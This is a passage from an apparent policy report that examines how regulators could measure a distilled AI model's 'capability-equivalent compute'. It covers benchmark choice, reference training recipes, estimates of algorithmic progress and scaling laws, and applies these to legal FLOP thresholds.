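Capability-equivalent compute avoids the problem because its definition doesn't refer to the teacher. To calculate it, a regulator needs the student's performance and a reference curve, and can obtain both without the cooperation of the teacher's developer. The regulator doesn't need to establish which model was the teacher, or whether there were several. This is probably the measure's strongest practical advantage over counting.

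The same property makes the measure broader than a rule about distillation. A model can have a high $A$ because it had a good teacher, because its developer chose better data, or because its architecture is more efficient than the reference recipe, and $A$ alone doesn't show which. SB 1047's clause covered any model that performed well enough, whatever the reason. To cover only distilled models, a legislature would also have to require proof of distillation, and would then face New York's problem of defining it. It could, however, ask developers the simpler question of whether they trained on another model's outputs, without asking about the teacher's compute.

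## Choosing the performance to match

A regulator calculating capability-equivalent compute can measure performance in four ways: loss on text that the models haven't trained on, the score on a single benchmark, a composite score across many benchmarks, or tests of the dangerous capabilities that worried the legislature. For models trained from scratch with the same recipe, the four measures should give broadly similar results, because such models tend to improve at most things together as compute grows. Distilled models often improve at some things and not at others, so the choice of measure can determine whether they cross the threshold.

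### Loss on held-out text

Loss is the performance measure that takes the least compute to evaluate. Measuring the example student's loss on 10 million tokens of held-out text (text it wasn't trained on) takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, a three-millionth of its training compute. Loss also falls smoothly as training compute grows, so a reference curve is easy to fit. However, the evaluator needs the probability the model gave to each token, which many commercial interfaces don't supply.

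Loss per token isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another's splits it into 200. If the first model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and the second has a loss of 2.4, their total losses for the passage are 500 and 480 nats. The second model predicted the text better, despite its higher loss per token. Dividing each total by the number of bytes gives 0.50 and 0.48 nats per byte, which can be compared directly.

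No such conversion exists for instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests as an assistant would. The tuning makes assistant-like replies more probable and ordinary web text less probable. Loss on ordinary text therefore tends to get worse while the model becomes more useful, and a reference curve for untuned models would understate the student's capability-equivalent compute. The developer could supply a copy of the model from before the tuning, but for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student that copy is Meta's Llama, whose loss reflects nothing the student learned from R1.

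Loss therefore works best for students that learn from a teacher during pretraining, as the smaller Gemma 2 models did, and only before they are tuned further. Even then, loss averages over every kind of text, so a student can get better at mathematics and worse at recalling facts with little change in loss.

### Single benchmarks and composites

A single benchmark measures one skill of a finished model, and anyone with access to the model can run a public benchmark cheaply. But the result may not hold even for a similar skill. *ReJump* (2025), a study of how models explore and backtrack while they reason, reports that a distilled model may do worse than its own base model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and better on Game of 24, a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24. Distillation had made the model more exploratory, which helped with the puzzle. A regulator using only one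 of these tests would conclude that distillation had weakened or strengthened the model, depending on which test it was.

A composite of many benchmarks is less sensitive to any one of them and is closer to what people mean by general capability. It takes more work, because someone has to run every reference model on every benchmark and maintain them all. It also hides where a student model is unusually strong, and choosing how much weight to give each benchmark is partly a policy decision.

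### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the abilities the law is about, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through dangerous laboratory work. They need specialists, secure handling and a version of the model that doesn't refuse to answer, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

They also make poor reference curves. If every reference model below $10^{25}$ FLOP scores zero, a student that also scores zero gets a figure at the bottom of the curve, however capable it is otherwise, while a student that answers one or two questions correctly could get a figure of $10^{25}$ FLOP. This is another reason to act on such scores directly instead of converting them into FLOP.

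General benchmarks are a risky substitute, though. A student that learned mostly mathematics and code might be better at hacking than other models with the same composite score, and worse at biology, which depends on detailed facts.

### What students learn from a teacher

In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claiming to have nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training data, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and rated about 70 percent of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

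The students did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. After the training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training had taught them to imitate ChatGPT's confident style but had not given them its knowledge. The larger student would have counted as roughly equal to ChatGPT if judged by crowd ratings, but as less capable than the model it started from if judged by factual questions.

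Narrow imitation worked better. The same two base models scored 22 and 27 after training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions.

Gudibande and colleagues also found no improvement in coding or problem solving, and this is the part that later work overturned. The main change was in the training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists about 805,000 samples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, nearly 30 times the largest imitation set of 2023. The reasoning samples contain whole worked solutions, and DeepSeek kept only those that reached the right answer. (Wani and colleagues assumed 750 tokens per sample. The higher count makes one pass of this training about seven times as expensive as they calculated, but that is still only 0.03 percent of the compute behind the Llama model.)

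The number of training examples may matter less than the worked solutions in them. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) cites a 32-billion-parameter student, s1-32B, that learned from 1,000 examples that included reasoning and beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 percent. The gains also go beyond style. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) drew 256 answers per question and found that a DeepSeek student had improved even on questions its base model almost never got right.

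The 2023 finding that student models improve mainly in areas where they have a lot of training data has held up better. Mathematics and code make up 75 percent of DeepSeek's samples and 92 percent of the tokens. Other science and engineering subjects make up about 1 percent.

### Strong in mathematics, weaker elsewhere

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) provides the most controlled evidence on uneven students. The researchers had one teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same prompts twice, with its reasoning mode on and then off. They trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on either the long reasoning answers or the short direct ones, so students of the same size differed only in the form of their training answers. One set of prompts had 1.3 million general questions, and the other had 300,000 mathematics questions. The main evaluation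 grouped its tests into four families.

The table compares the 7-billion-parameter reasoning student with three direct-answer students, all trained on the mathematics prompts. The last row is the plain average of the other four.

| Tests | Reasoning, 7B | Direct, 3B | Direct, 7B | Direct, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 60.4 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 70.8 |
| General, multiple choice | 83.2 | 70.0 | 76.5 | 81.5 |
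| Mathematics, open-ended | 73.6 | 45.5 | 59.6 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 87.3 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 83.8 |
| Average | 76.1 | 60.1 | 70.4 | 75.6 |

The reasoning student outscores a direct-answer student twice its size on three families of tests, but barely beats one less than half its size on the fourth. A composite score would place it level with the 14-billion-parameter student and hide this weakness. The fourth family tests reading comprehension and instruction following, so missing facts alone don't explain the weakness.

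Two details limit what a regulator can conclude from these numbers. The penalty on general open-ended tests shrinks from 23.6 points in the smallest students to 1.6 in the largest, so a student with 100 billion parameters might well perform more evenly across tests. And every student in the study, including the direct-answer ones, learned from the teacher, so none can serve as a reference for a model trained from scratch. The study was designed to find how best to use training compute. Reasoning answers are 5 to 20 times longer and take correspondingly more compute to train on, and at equal training compute a larger direct-answer student usually did at least as well.

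Wani and colleagues instead compared existing models, running six themselves and taking the other scores from public sources. One comparison shows the unevenness. DeepSeek and Alibaba each trained a finished model from Qwen3 8B Base. DeepSeek's model, trained on answers from a newer version of R1, scored 86 on the 2024 AIME, against 76 for Alibaba's model and 85.7 for the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 61.1, against 62 for Alibaba's model and 71.1 for the larger one. DeepSeek's model therefore matches one of Alibaba's largest models in mathematics but only Alibaba's model of the same size in science.

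Wani and colleagues calculate that the larger model took nearly 60,000 times as much training compute as the student, but they again leave out the student's pretraining. They also count all 235 billion of the larger model's parameters, although only 22 billion are active for any one token. Correcting both brings the ratio below three. They label Alibaba's Qwen3 8B "vanilla", their term for a model trained from scratch, but *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) notes that Alibaba distilled it too.

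A more extreme case is a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on solutions from stronger teachers and then with reinforcement learning. The model scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME, in the range of models with 671 billion and a trillion parameters, but trailed larger models on GPQA Diamond. The researchers suggest that reasoning can be compressed into a small model, while storing knowledge takes many parameters.

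*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) offers some support for this. Between Qwen models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, accuracy on quick answers, which the study treats as a measure of knowledge, rose from 53.9 to 79.5 percent. The benefit of deliberate reasoning grew mainly up to about 8 billion parameters. If reference models behave the same way, a reference curve for reasoning will flatten early, and a gain of a few points on the flat part of the curve could multiply a student's capability-equivalent compute.

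The effect of distillation also depends on when in training it takes place. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, trained students with 1 billion parameters to match a teacher's probabilities. When the students started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall. When they had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation produced a higher average reasoning score than ordinary training on the same text (36.1 versus 26.1) but lower factual recall (29.0 versus 30.3).

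He and colleagues trace the loss to the teacher's uncertainty. By that stage the student recalled 67 percent of the facts the teacher was most confident about, but only 5 percent of those it was least confident about. Most of the facts the student had yet to learn were therefore ones for which the teacher spread its probability over many answers. For the most uncertain facts, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer only about half as hard as ordinary training did. The gap in recall nearly closed after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, partly because the ordinarily trained model forgot more. An evaluator should therefore test the version the developer intends to release, since an earlier one may have a different profile.

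### One student, three figures

Suppose reference models trained with $10^{24}$, $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP have the scores below, and the example student takes the same three tests. All the scores are invented.

| Test | $10^{24}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ | Student | $A$ (FLOP) | Equivalence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 60 | 80 | 74 | $5.0 \times 10^{25}$ | 8.4 |
| Science | 45 | 60 | 75 | 57 | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.05 |
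| Factual recall | 30 | 45 | 60 | 36 | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.42 |

In mathematics, the student's 74 lies 14 of the 20 points between the second and third reference models. If scores rise evenly with each tenfold increase in compute, then

$$A = 10^{25 + 14/20} = 10^{25.7} \approx 5.0 \times 10^{25}$$

and the other two figures follow in the same way. The highest is 20 times the lowest. The student is well above the European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in mathematics and below it in the other two subjects.

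Taking the highest figure makes sense if the rule only triggers further tests, because one strong ability is enough to make a model dangerous. But each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of three independent tests has a 10 percent chance of wrongly placing a student above the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent.

An average suits a law about general capability, but it lets poor factual recall cancel out exceptional mathematics. The result also depends on the kind of average. The arithmetic mean of the three figures is $2.0 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the European threshold, while the geometric mean is $9.3 \times 10^{24}$, which is below it.

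Reporting a separate figure for each domain keeps the most information, and a regulator can act on each one directly. For example, a high figure in mathematics and code could lead to tests of hacking ability, and a high figure in biology to tests related to weapons. But laws such as the EU AI Act set one threshold for the whole model. Under those laws, it is probably most defensible to use the highest figure from a short, fixed list of domains to trigger tests, and a composite figure for any presumption that brings the full set of duties.

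### Ceilings, leaks and faulty questions

Models with very different abilities can get similar scores on a benchmark when both are near its ceiling. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists MATH-500 scores of 92.8 and 93.9 for DeepSeek's 7- and 14-billion-parameter students, but scores of 55.5 and 69.7 on the harder AIME 2024. A regulator who had only the MATH-500 scores would treat the two students as nearly equal. A score near 100 percent sets a lower bound on a student's capability-equivalent compute but no upper bound, because harder questions might have shown that the student matches a much larger model.

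If test questions or answers were in the student's training data, its score can rise without any gain in ability, making its figure too high. Leaks into the reference models' training data inflate the curve instead, so the student's figure is too low. Developers usually check for leaks by searching the training text for passages that overlap with the test, as Xu and colleagues did.

This check can fail for a distilled model, because its teacher may have seen the questions. *Data Laundering* (2024) showed that benchmark knowledge can pass from teacher to student through other training data, and suggests that this data needn't be meaningful. Searching the student's training text for the questions would then find nothing. An evaluator would also have to examine the teacher's data, or use questions written after both models finished training. Xu and colleagues similarly tested their model on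 programming contests from the weeks before their report, and it solved 96.1 percent of the problems.

Faulty questions put the highest achievable score below 100 percent. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, asks models to fix real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the set. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved everything correctly could score as low as 84 percent. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. For capability-equivalent compute, these faults matter most near the top of the scale, where a few points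 can separate reference models trained with very different amounts of compute.

Even a sound benchmark may not stay useful for long. In the scores that Wani and colleagues collected, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o got 9.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, and the May 2025 version of R1 got 91.4 percent, close to the maximum. A statute may stay in force for much longer than a year, so it shouldn't name its benchmarks. Whoever maintains the reference curve should keep the reference models so that they can be tested on new benchmarks.

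### Matching the test conditions

A score also depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools, thinking time and fine-tuning that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. Unequal elicitation can distort the comparison as much as a bad test. Without further training, Xu and colleagues raised their student model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 76.4 to 80.6 by using more computation to check answers. DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 78.3, so which of the two models ranked higher depended on the test procedure.

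Testing both models without written reasoning doesn't solve the problem. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that reasoning improved accuracy on MATH-500 by about 10 percent for DeepSeek's distilled students and about 5 percent for the full R1, so a test without it would make the students look weaker relative to their teacher. Reasoning also helps more on some tests than on others. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) observes that no amount of computation during answering can recover a missing fact. A search engine can supply the fact, but then the test no longer measures what the model knows.

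A fair comparison gives the student and the reference models the same maximum number of tokens, the same tools and the same number of attempts. The prompts needn't be identical. Boizard and colleagues gave three examples to the untuned base models and none to their distilled models, which is reasonable because a base model may not recognise an instruction. It is better to spend equal effort finding a good prompt for each model than to use the same wording for all of them. A regulator could also run the comparison at a low and a high token limit to see whether the student's advantage depends on long thinking.

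One run is rarely enough to measure a model's performance. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran one of DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter students 25 times on the 2024 AIME, and its scores ranged from 56.7 to 80.0, with an average of 70.0. In the invented example above, a swing of that size in mathematics would change $A$ by a factor of about 15.

### A checklist for selecting tests

1. List the abilities that matter to the law, and choose at least one test for each. Include one of factual recall, where distilled students are often weak.
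2. Use loss only for models that haven't had instruction tuning, and measure it per byte if the tokenizers differ.
3. Check that the reference models' scores are well spread out around the threshold. As a rule of thumb, a reference model at the threshold should score between 20 and 80 percent.
4. Keep some questions private, and write some after the student and its teacher have finished training.
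5. Have experts review the questions that strong models miss, and rescore every model after a correction.
6. Write down the token limit, tools, number of attempts and number of runs, and apply them to the student and the reference models alike.
7. Test the version that the developer will release.
8. Fix the list of tests and the rule for combining them before anyone sees the student's scores, so that nobody can pick the tests that give a convenient answer.
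9. Set a date for replacing each test, and keep the reference models available to take the new one.

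## Choosing the from-scratch recipe to compare with

Even after a regulator has chosen the tests, a student's score has no single equivalent in FLOP, because some ways of training from scratch need far more compute than others to reach it. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to improve training data, reports a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, which takes about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Averaged over 53 language tasks, it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A student with the same average score would have a capability-equivalent compute about 6.6 times higher if the regulator compared it with Llama 3's recipe instead of DataComp-LM's.

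Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a function that helps to convert between recipes. If a new recipe needs only $C/f(C)$ to match what an old recipe achieves with $C$, then $f(C)$ is the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain at that scale. The student's figure under the new recipe is

$$A_{\text{new}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{f(A_{\text{old}})}$$

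A regulator can measure $f$ once with small models and convert any compute figure by division if $f$ is the same at every scale. For some changes in method, however, $f$ grows with compute, so a value measured on small models can be badly wrong near a legal threshold.

### Four possible references

A legislature could name a recipe from a particular year and keep it permanently. A given level of performance would then always correspond to the same compute figure, so developers with equally capable models would be treated equally. But the threshold would cover more models as methods improved. The words "in 2024" in California's SB 1047 would have had this effect.

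Comparing the student with the best recipe known today makes the standard rise each year instead. Suppose a student has a figure of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP under the recipe of the year it came out. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, its figure after $t$ years is $3 \times 10^{25}/g^t$. After two years, that is $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ with threefold yearly improvement and $8.3 \times 10^{23}$ with sixfold. The unchanged student's figure has fallen from three times the European threshold to a third or a twelfth of it. Developers who release equally capable models at the same time still get equal treatment, but an identical model released two years later might fall below the threshold. The best recipe may also be a company secret, so a regulator would have to use the best public one.

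Developers could also use their own recipes, which they know best and often already have scaling curves for. The comparison then isolates what the teacher contributed. But this choice is unfair between developers. Suppose two students have identical scores, and one developer would have needed $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach them from scratch while the other, with a poorer method, would have needed $2.1 \times 10^{25}$. Only the second developer's student exceeds the European threshold. Also, a company that has only ever distilled other companies' models has no from-scratch recipe to use. These problems matter much less in a company's internal safety policy, where the same developer trains all the models.

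The cheapest option is a curve through published models, because nobody has to train anything. It treats equal students equally, but it mixes recipes, and larger models tend to be newer and to use better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on it. The researchers also looked within three generations of Meta's Llama models, where each generation shares a recipe, and found that capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At that rate, a gain of 0.55 units takes

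$$e^{0.55/0.168} \approx 26$$

times as much compute. Yet the compute behind notable models grew only about 4.1 times a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. A curve through the leading models of successive years would therefore credit roughly a fourfold increase in compute with a gain that takes a 26-fold increase under a fixed recipe. A student one year's progress ahead of the last reference model would get a figure about six times too low. As new models come out, the average also moves, and some of them will be distilled models whose developers haven't said so.

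For thresholds that already exist in FLOP, the most defensible reference is probably the best public recipe at the time the student finished training, and the student's figure should stay fixed after that. This compares the student with what others could have trained from scratch at the time, and other people's later research doesn't change the developer's duties. A law aimed at a specific level of danger has more reason to keep the same recipe over time, because a model doesn't become safer when someone finds a way to train its equal with less compute.

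### How fast recipes improve

Unless the reference recipe is frozen, it depends on how fast training methods improve, and researchers disagree about that rate by more than a factor of ten. Attempts to measure it go back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that such estimates can vary about tenfold between an easy and a difficult performance target, because an older method can reach an easy target with a little more compute but may struggle to reach a hard one at all.

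For language models, the usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). From more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their 95 percent interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by one of the researchers, gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year after a data update. It also concedes the serious criticism that the estimate assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any one time. If that is false, progress could be as much as nine times slower.

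The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues is about sixfold a year, but the confidence intervals for the three Llama generations together run from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope within each generation, which is estimated from only four models. The slopes are 0.18 and 0.20 for the first two generations but 0.12 for Llama 3.1, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. A flatter slope implies a smaller benefit from compute, so more of the improvement is attributed to better methods.

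A still higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. For each of a series of benchmark scores, it tracks how the least compute any model had needed to reach that score changed between 2023 and 2025. The median improvement is 16-fold a year, and the weighted average is about 60-fold. Individual score levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models have a large influence. After a critic suggested that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were behind the result, the author reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The author's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

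MIRI deliberately includes distilled models in its estimate, because it wants to measure how quickly other developers can catch up by any means. Using this rate to update a from-scratch reference would be a mistake. Better distillation would raise the rate and so lower the student's figure, even though that figure is meant to show how much the student gained from a teacher. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out known distilled models and is closer to what a regulator needs.

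Gundlach and colleagues explain another part of the disagreement. To find out which innovations had saved compute, they trained small models and compared transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold saving from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. Much of the apparently steady progress in methods may therefore have come from using one good method with more and more compute.

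The measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at a constant twofold advantage. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the results for 2023 are extrapolations across several orders of magnitude. Even so, a regulator shouldn't take a yearly rate from one study and apply it to a different reference recipe.

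Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried a more direct approach. They combined public model recipes and public training data of successive years from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations and compared their benchmark scores. The joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year at up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, but they warn that many gains may appear only at larger scales. The table applies the main estimates to the student with an initial figure of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

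| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year | Figure after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models trained on public recipes and data | 1.57 | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly architecture, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1 | $6.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks, without known distilled models | 6 | $8.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
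| MIRI, median | Benchmarks, with distilled models | 16 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MIRI, weighted average | Benchmarks, with distilled models | 60 | $8.3 \times 10^{21}$ |

Only the lowest rate leaves the student above the European threshold. A regulator that updates its reference should therefore train new reference models instead of dividing an old figure by an assumed rate.

### Training data

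Two developers can use the same architecture and compute and get very different curves because one has better data. In Patel and Han's experiment, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was worth a factor of 12 in compute, compared with 3.7 for all the changes to the models. Gundlach and colleagues report a claimed tenfold gain from the DataComp-LM data, although most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another.

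Multiplying these factors can overstate their combined effect. Patel and Han's separate gains for data and models would give a 44-fold improvement if multiplied, but their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. When Gundlach and colleagues combined changes to the model, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, where multiplication predicted 21.7-fold. A regulator therefore can't calculate a reference by combining one study's gain for data with another's for architecture.

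The value of a dataset also depends on the benchmarks. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, which includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than an older and much smaller set of web pages, probably because their benchmarks mostly test knowledge of ordinary English prose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects training documents for their similarity to the benchmarks, which on average saved more compute than any other selection method in the comparison. If the reference models are trained this way, they will score unusually well for their compute, and every student's capability-equivalent compute will be lower.

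A good dataset can also be too small for the reference model. At $10^{25}$ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal model has about 290 billion parameters and needs 5.8 trillion tokens. The 2019 dataset in Patel and Han's study has about 9 billion tokens, so training would repeat it about 640 times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in filtering, which improves a dataset but shrinks it. It finds that the value of repeating good data depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training. The dataset that performs best with small models may therefore be a poor choice for a reference model near the threshold.

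### Text written by other models

The definition requires a reference trained from scratch, but many recent recipes include text generated by other models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) notes that the makers of one public dataset used a model to rephrase two trillion tokens of web text, and that several recent language models were pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. According to *It's All Training* (2026), developers now use synthetic text in every phase of training. Synthetic text can have a large effect. *BeyondWeb* (2025) cites models with fewer than 2 billion parameters that outperformed much larger ones after training on a mix of synthetic and ordinary text.

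If the reference models learn from such text, the curve already includes some of the benefit of distillation. Students then get lower figures, which reflect only what they gained beyond the usual amount of help. The curve may also be unreliable at the top. According to Epoch AI's essay, distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability more cheaply but not exceed the teacher's level. A reference recipe that relies on a teacher could therefore improve quickly with compute and then level off near the teacher's performance.

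A reference without model-written text is possible. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) uses a baseline built from unfiltered pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. But unfiltered web text is poor training data by current standards, so using it would overstate the compute needed to match every student. Recent crawls also contain pages that people wrote with chatbots. A regulator could use older pages and filter them well, but they would lack recent knowledge that the tests may cover.

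Allowing a limited amount of rephrased text may be more realistic. The rule could name the model that does the rephrasing and require it to be much weaker than the reference models near the threshold. That would rule out a strong teacher but wouldn't remove the benefit entirely, because even a teacher no larger than the student can help.

### When no amount of compute is enough

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, provide a case in which a student has no finite equivalent. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. The standard recipe began to overfit, meaning that it memorised its training text and got worse on new text, when they repeated the data too often or made the model too large. Its best loss was about 3.75. With much stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising,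 larger models kept improving. The fitted curve was

$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. However large the model, the predicted loss never goes below 3.43.

The researchers then trained eight models with 300 million parameters each and averaged their predictions, which gave a loss of 3.32. They distilled this group into a single model of 300 million parameters, which reached 3.36. That is 0.07 below the regularised recipe's estimated floor, and the gap is probably real, because repeated runs moved the floor by at most 0.02. No amount of compute brings the regularised recipe down to the student's loss, so $A$ doesn't exist. The teachers had trained on the same 200 million tokens, however, and a reference recipe that allows groups of models has an estimated floor of 3.17. Against that recipe, the student should have a finite $A$.

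An obsolete recipe can cause the same problem even with plenty of data. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* observes that early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to reach a demanding target. This may also become true of a recipe that a law leaves unchanged for too long.

A regulator can decide whether a student is above the threshold without a finite figure for its capability-equivalent compute. If a reference model trained on the threshold amount of compute performs worse than the student, the student is above the threshold, even if more compute would never close the gap and $A$ is therefore not finite. The regulator can report that the figure exceeds the largest budget it has tested. But the comparison is only meaningful if the reference has enough data. Against the regularised recipe with 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues' tiny student would count as exceeding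 $10^{26}$ FLOP, although it is far weaker than any model the American laws are meant to cover.

### Model size and length of training

A reference model can have the same number of parameters as the student, or whatever number reaches the student's performance most cheaply. The usual scaling law, which the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues takes as its starting point, makes the difference clear:

$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

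Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, and $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. If the reference has to have the student's size $N_S$, only the number of tokens can change. To reach the student's loss $L_S$, it needs

$$D = \left(\frac{b}{L_S - E - a/N_S^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

As $L_S$ approaches $E + a/N_S^{\alpha}$, the number of tokens grows without limit, and a student with a lower loss has no finite equivalent at its own size. A larger reference model could still match it. Because the measure is defined as the least compute needed to match the student, the reference model's size should be left free, which can lower the figure but never raise it.

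Holding the size fixed measures only how much longer a developer would have had to train the same network without a teacher. That may interest a regulator worried about capable models that need little computation to run. The compute-optimal model at $10^{25}$ FLOP has 290 billion parameters, so each token it produces takes nearly three times as much computation as a token from the 100-billion-parameter example student. But a rule could address the computation needed to run a model separately from the amount used to train it.

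A similar choice is how long to train the reference models. If they train for as long relative to their size as the example student, a model trained by the same recipe without a teacher has an equivalence ratio of 1, which makes the effect of distillation easy to see. Against compute-optimal models, its ratio is below 1. The compute-optimal comparison fits the definition better, but a law that used it alone could exempt a model because its developer trained it inefficiently. The law should therefore cover a model if either its own compute or its capability-equivalent compute passes the threshold.

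"Compute-optimal" isn't a fixed standard either. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting more of the budget into model size, but in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase size and data equally. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that following the newer advice cuts the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of leading models.

The same ambiguity affected a safety decision. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said the model was more capable than its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, but hadn't reached the fourfold increase in effective compute that would trigger new tests. Outside readers disagreed about what this meant. On one reading, two models have the same effective compute if the company's scaling curve predicts the same performance for both. On the other, effective compute is the training compute multiplied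 by a factor for better methods, which researchers measure by comparing compute-optimal models.

The two readings give different results if the new model trained for longer relative to its size than the old one, as some readers suspected of Sonnet. As an invented example, suppose the old model was compute-optimal and took $10^{25}$ FLOP. The new model takes $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with methods three times as efficient, but because of its long training it performs only as well as a compute-optimal model that used the same methods and $10^{25}$ FLOP. Multiplying actual compute by three gives an increase of 4.5 times, which triggers the tests, while going by performance gives an increase of 3 times, which doesn't. Capability-equivalent compute follows the performance reading, but a law would have to specify that reading explicitly.

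### What a rule has to specify

Two laboratories will get the same curve only if the rule settles at least the following choices.

| Choice | What to specify | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The year of the recipe, and whether a model's figure changes later | About 3 to 6 times per year on central estimates |
| Data | A named dataset, its filtering and how often training may repeat it | About 10 times |
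| Model-written text | Which models may write or rephrase text, and how much of it | Poorly known |
| Later training | Instruction tuning and reasoning training | About 10 times for reasoning |
| Size | Free, or fixed to the student's | From none to no finite figure |
| Training length | Tokens per parameter, or a named rule for finding the optimum | About 2 to 4 times between the 2020 and 2022 rules |
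| Fitting | The range of budgets, the number of runs and the formula | Larger the further the curve extends beyond the tested models |

The estimate for reasoning comes from a 2025 analysis that Gundlach and colleagues cite, and it applies to early reasoning models on a few benchmarks.

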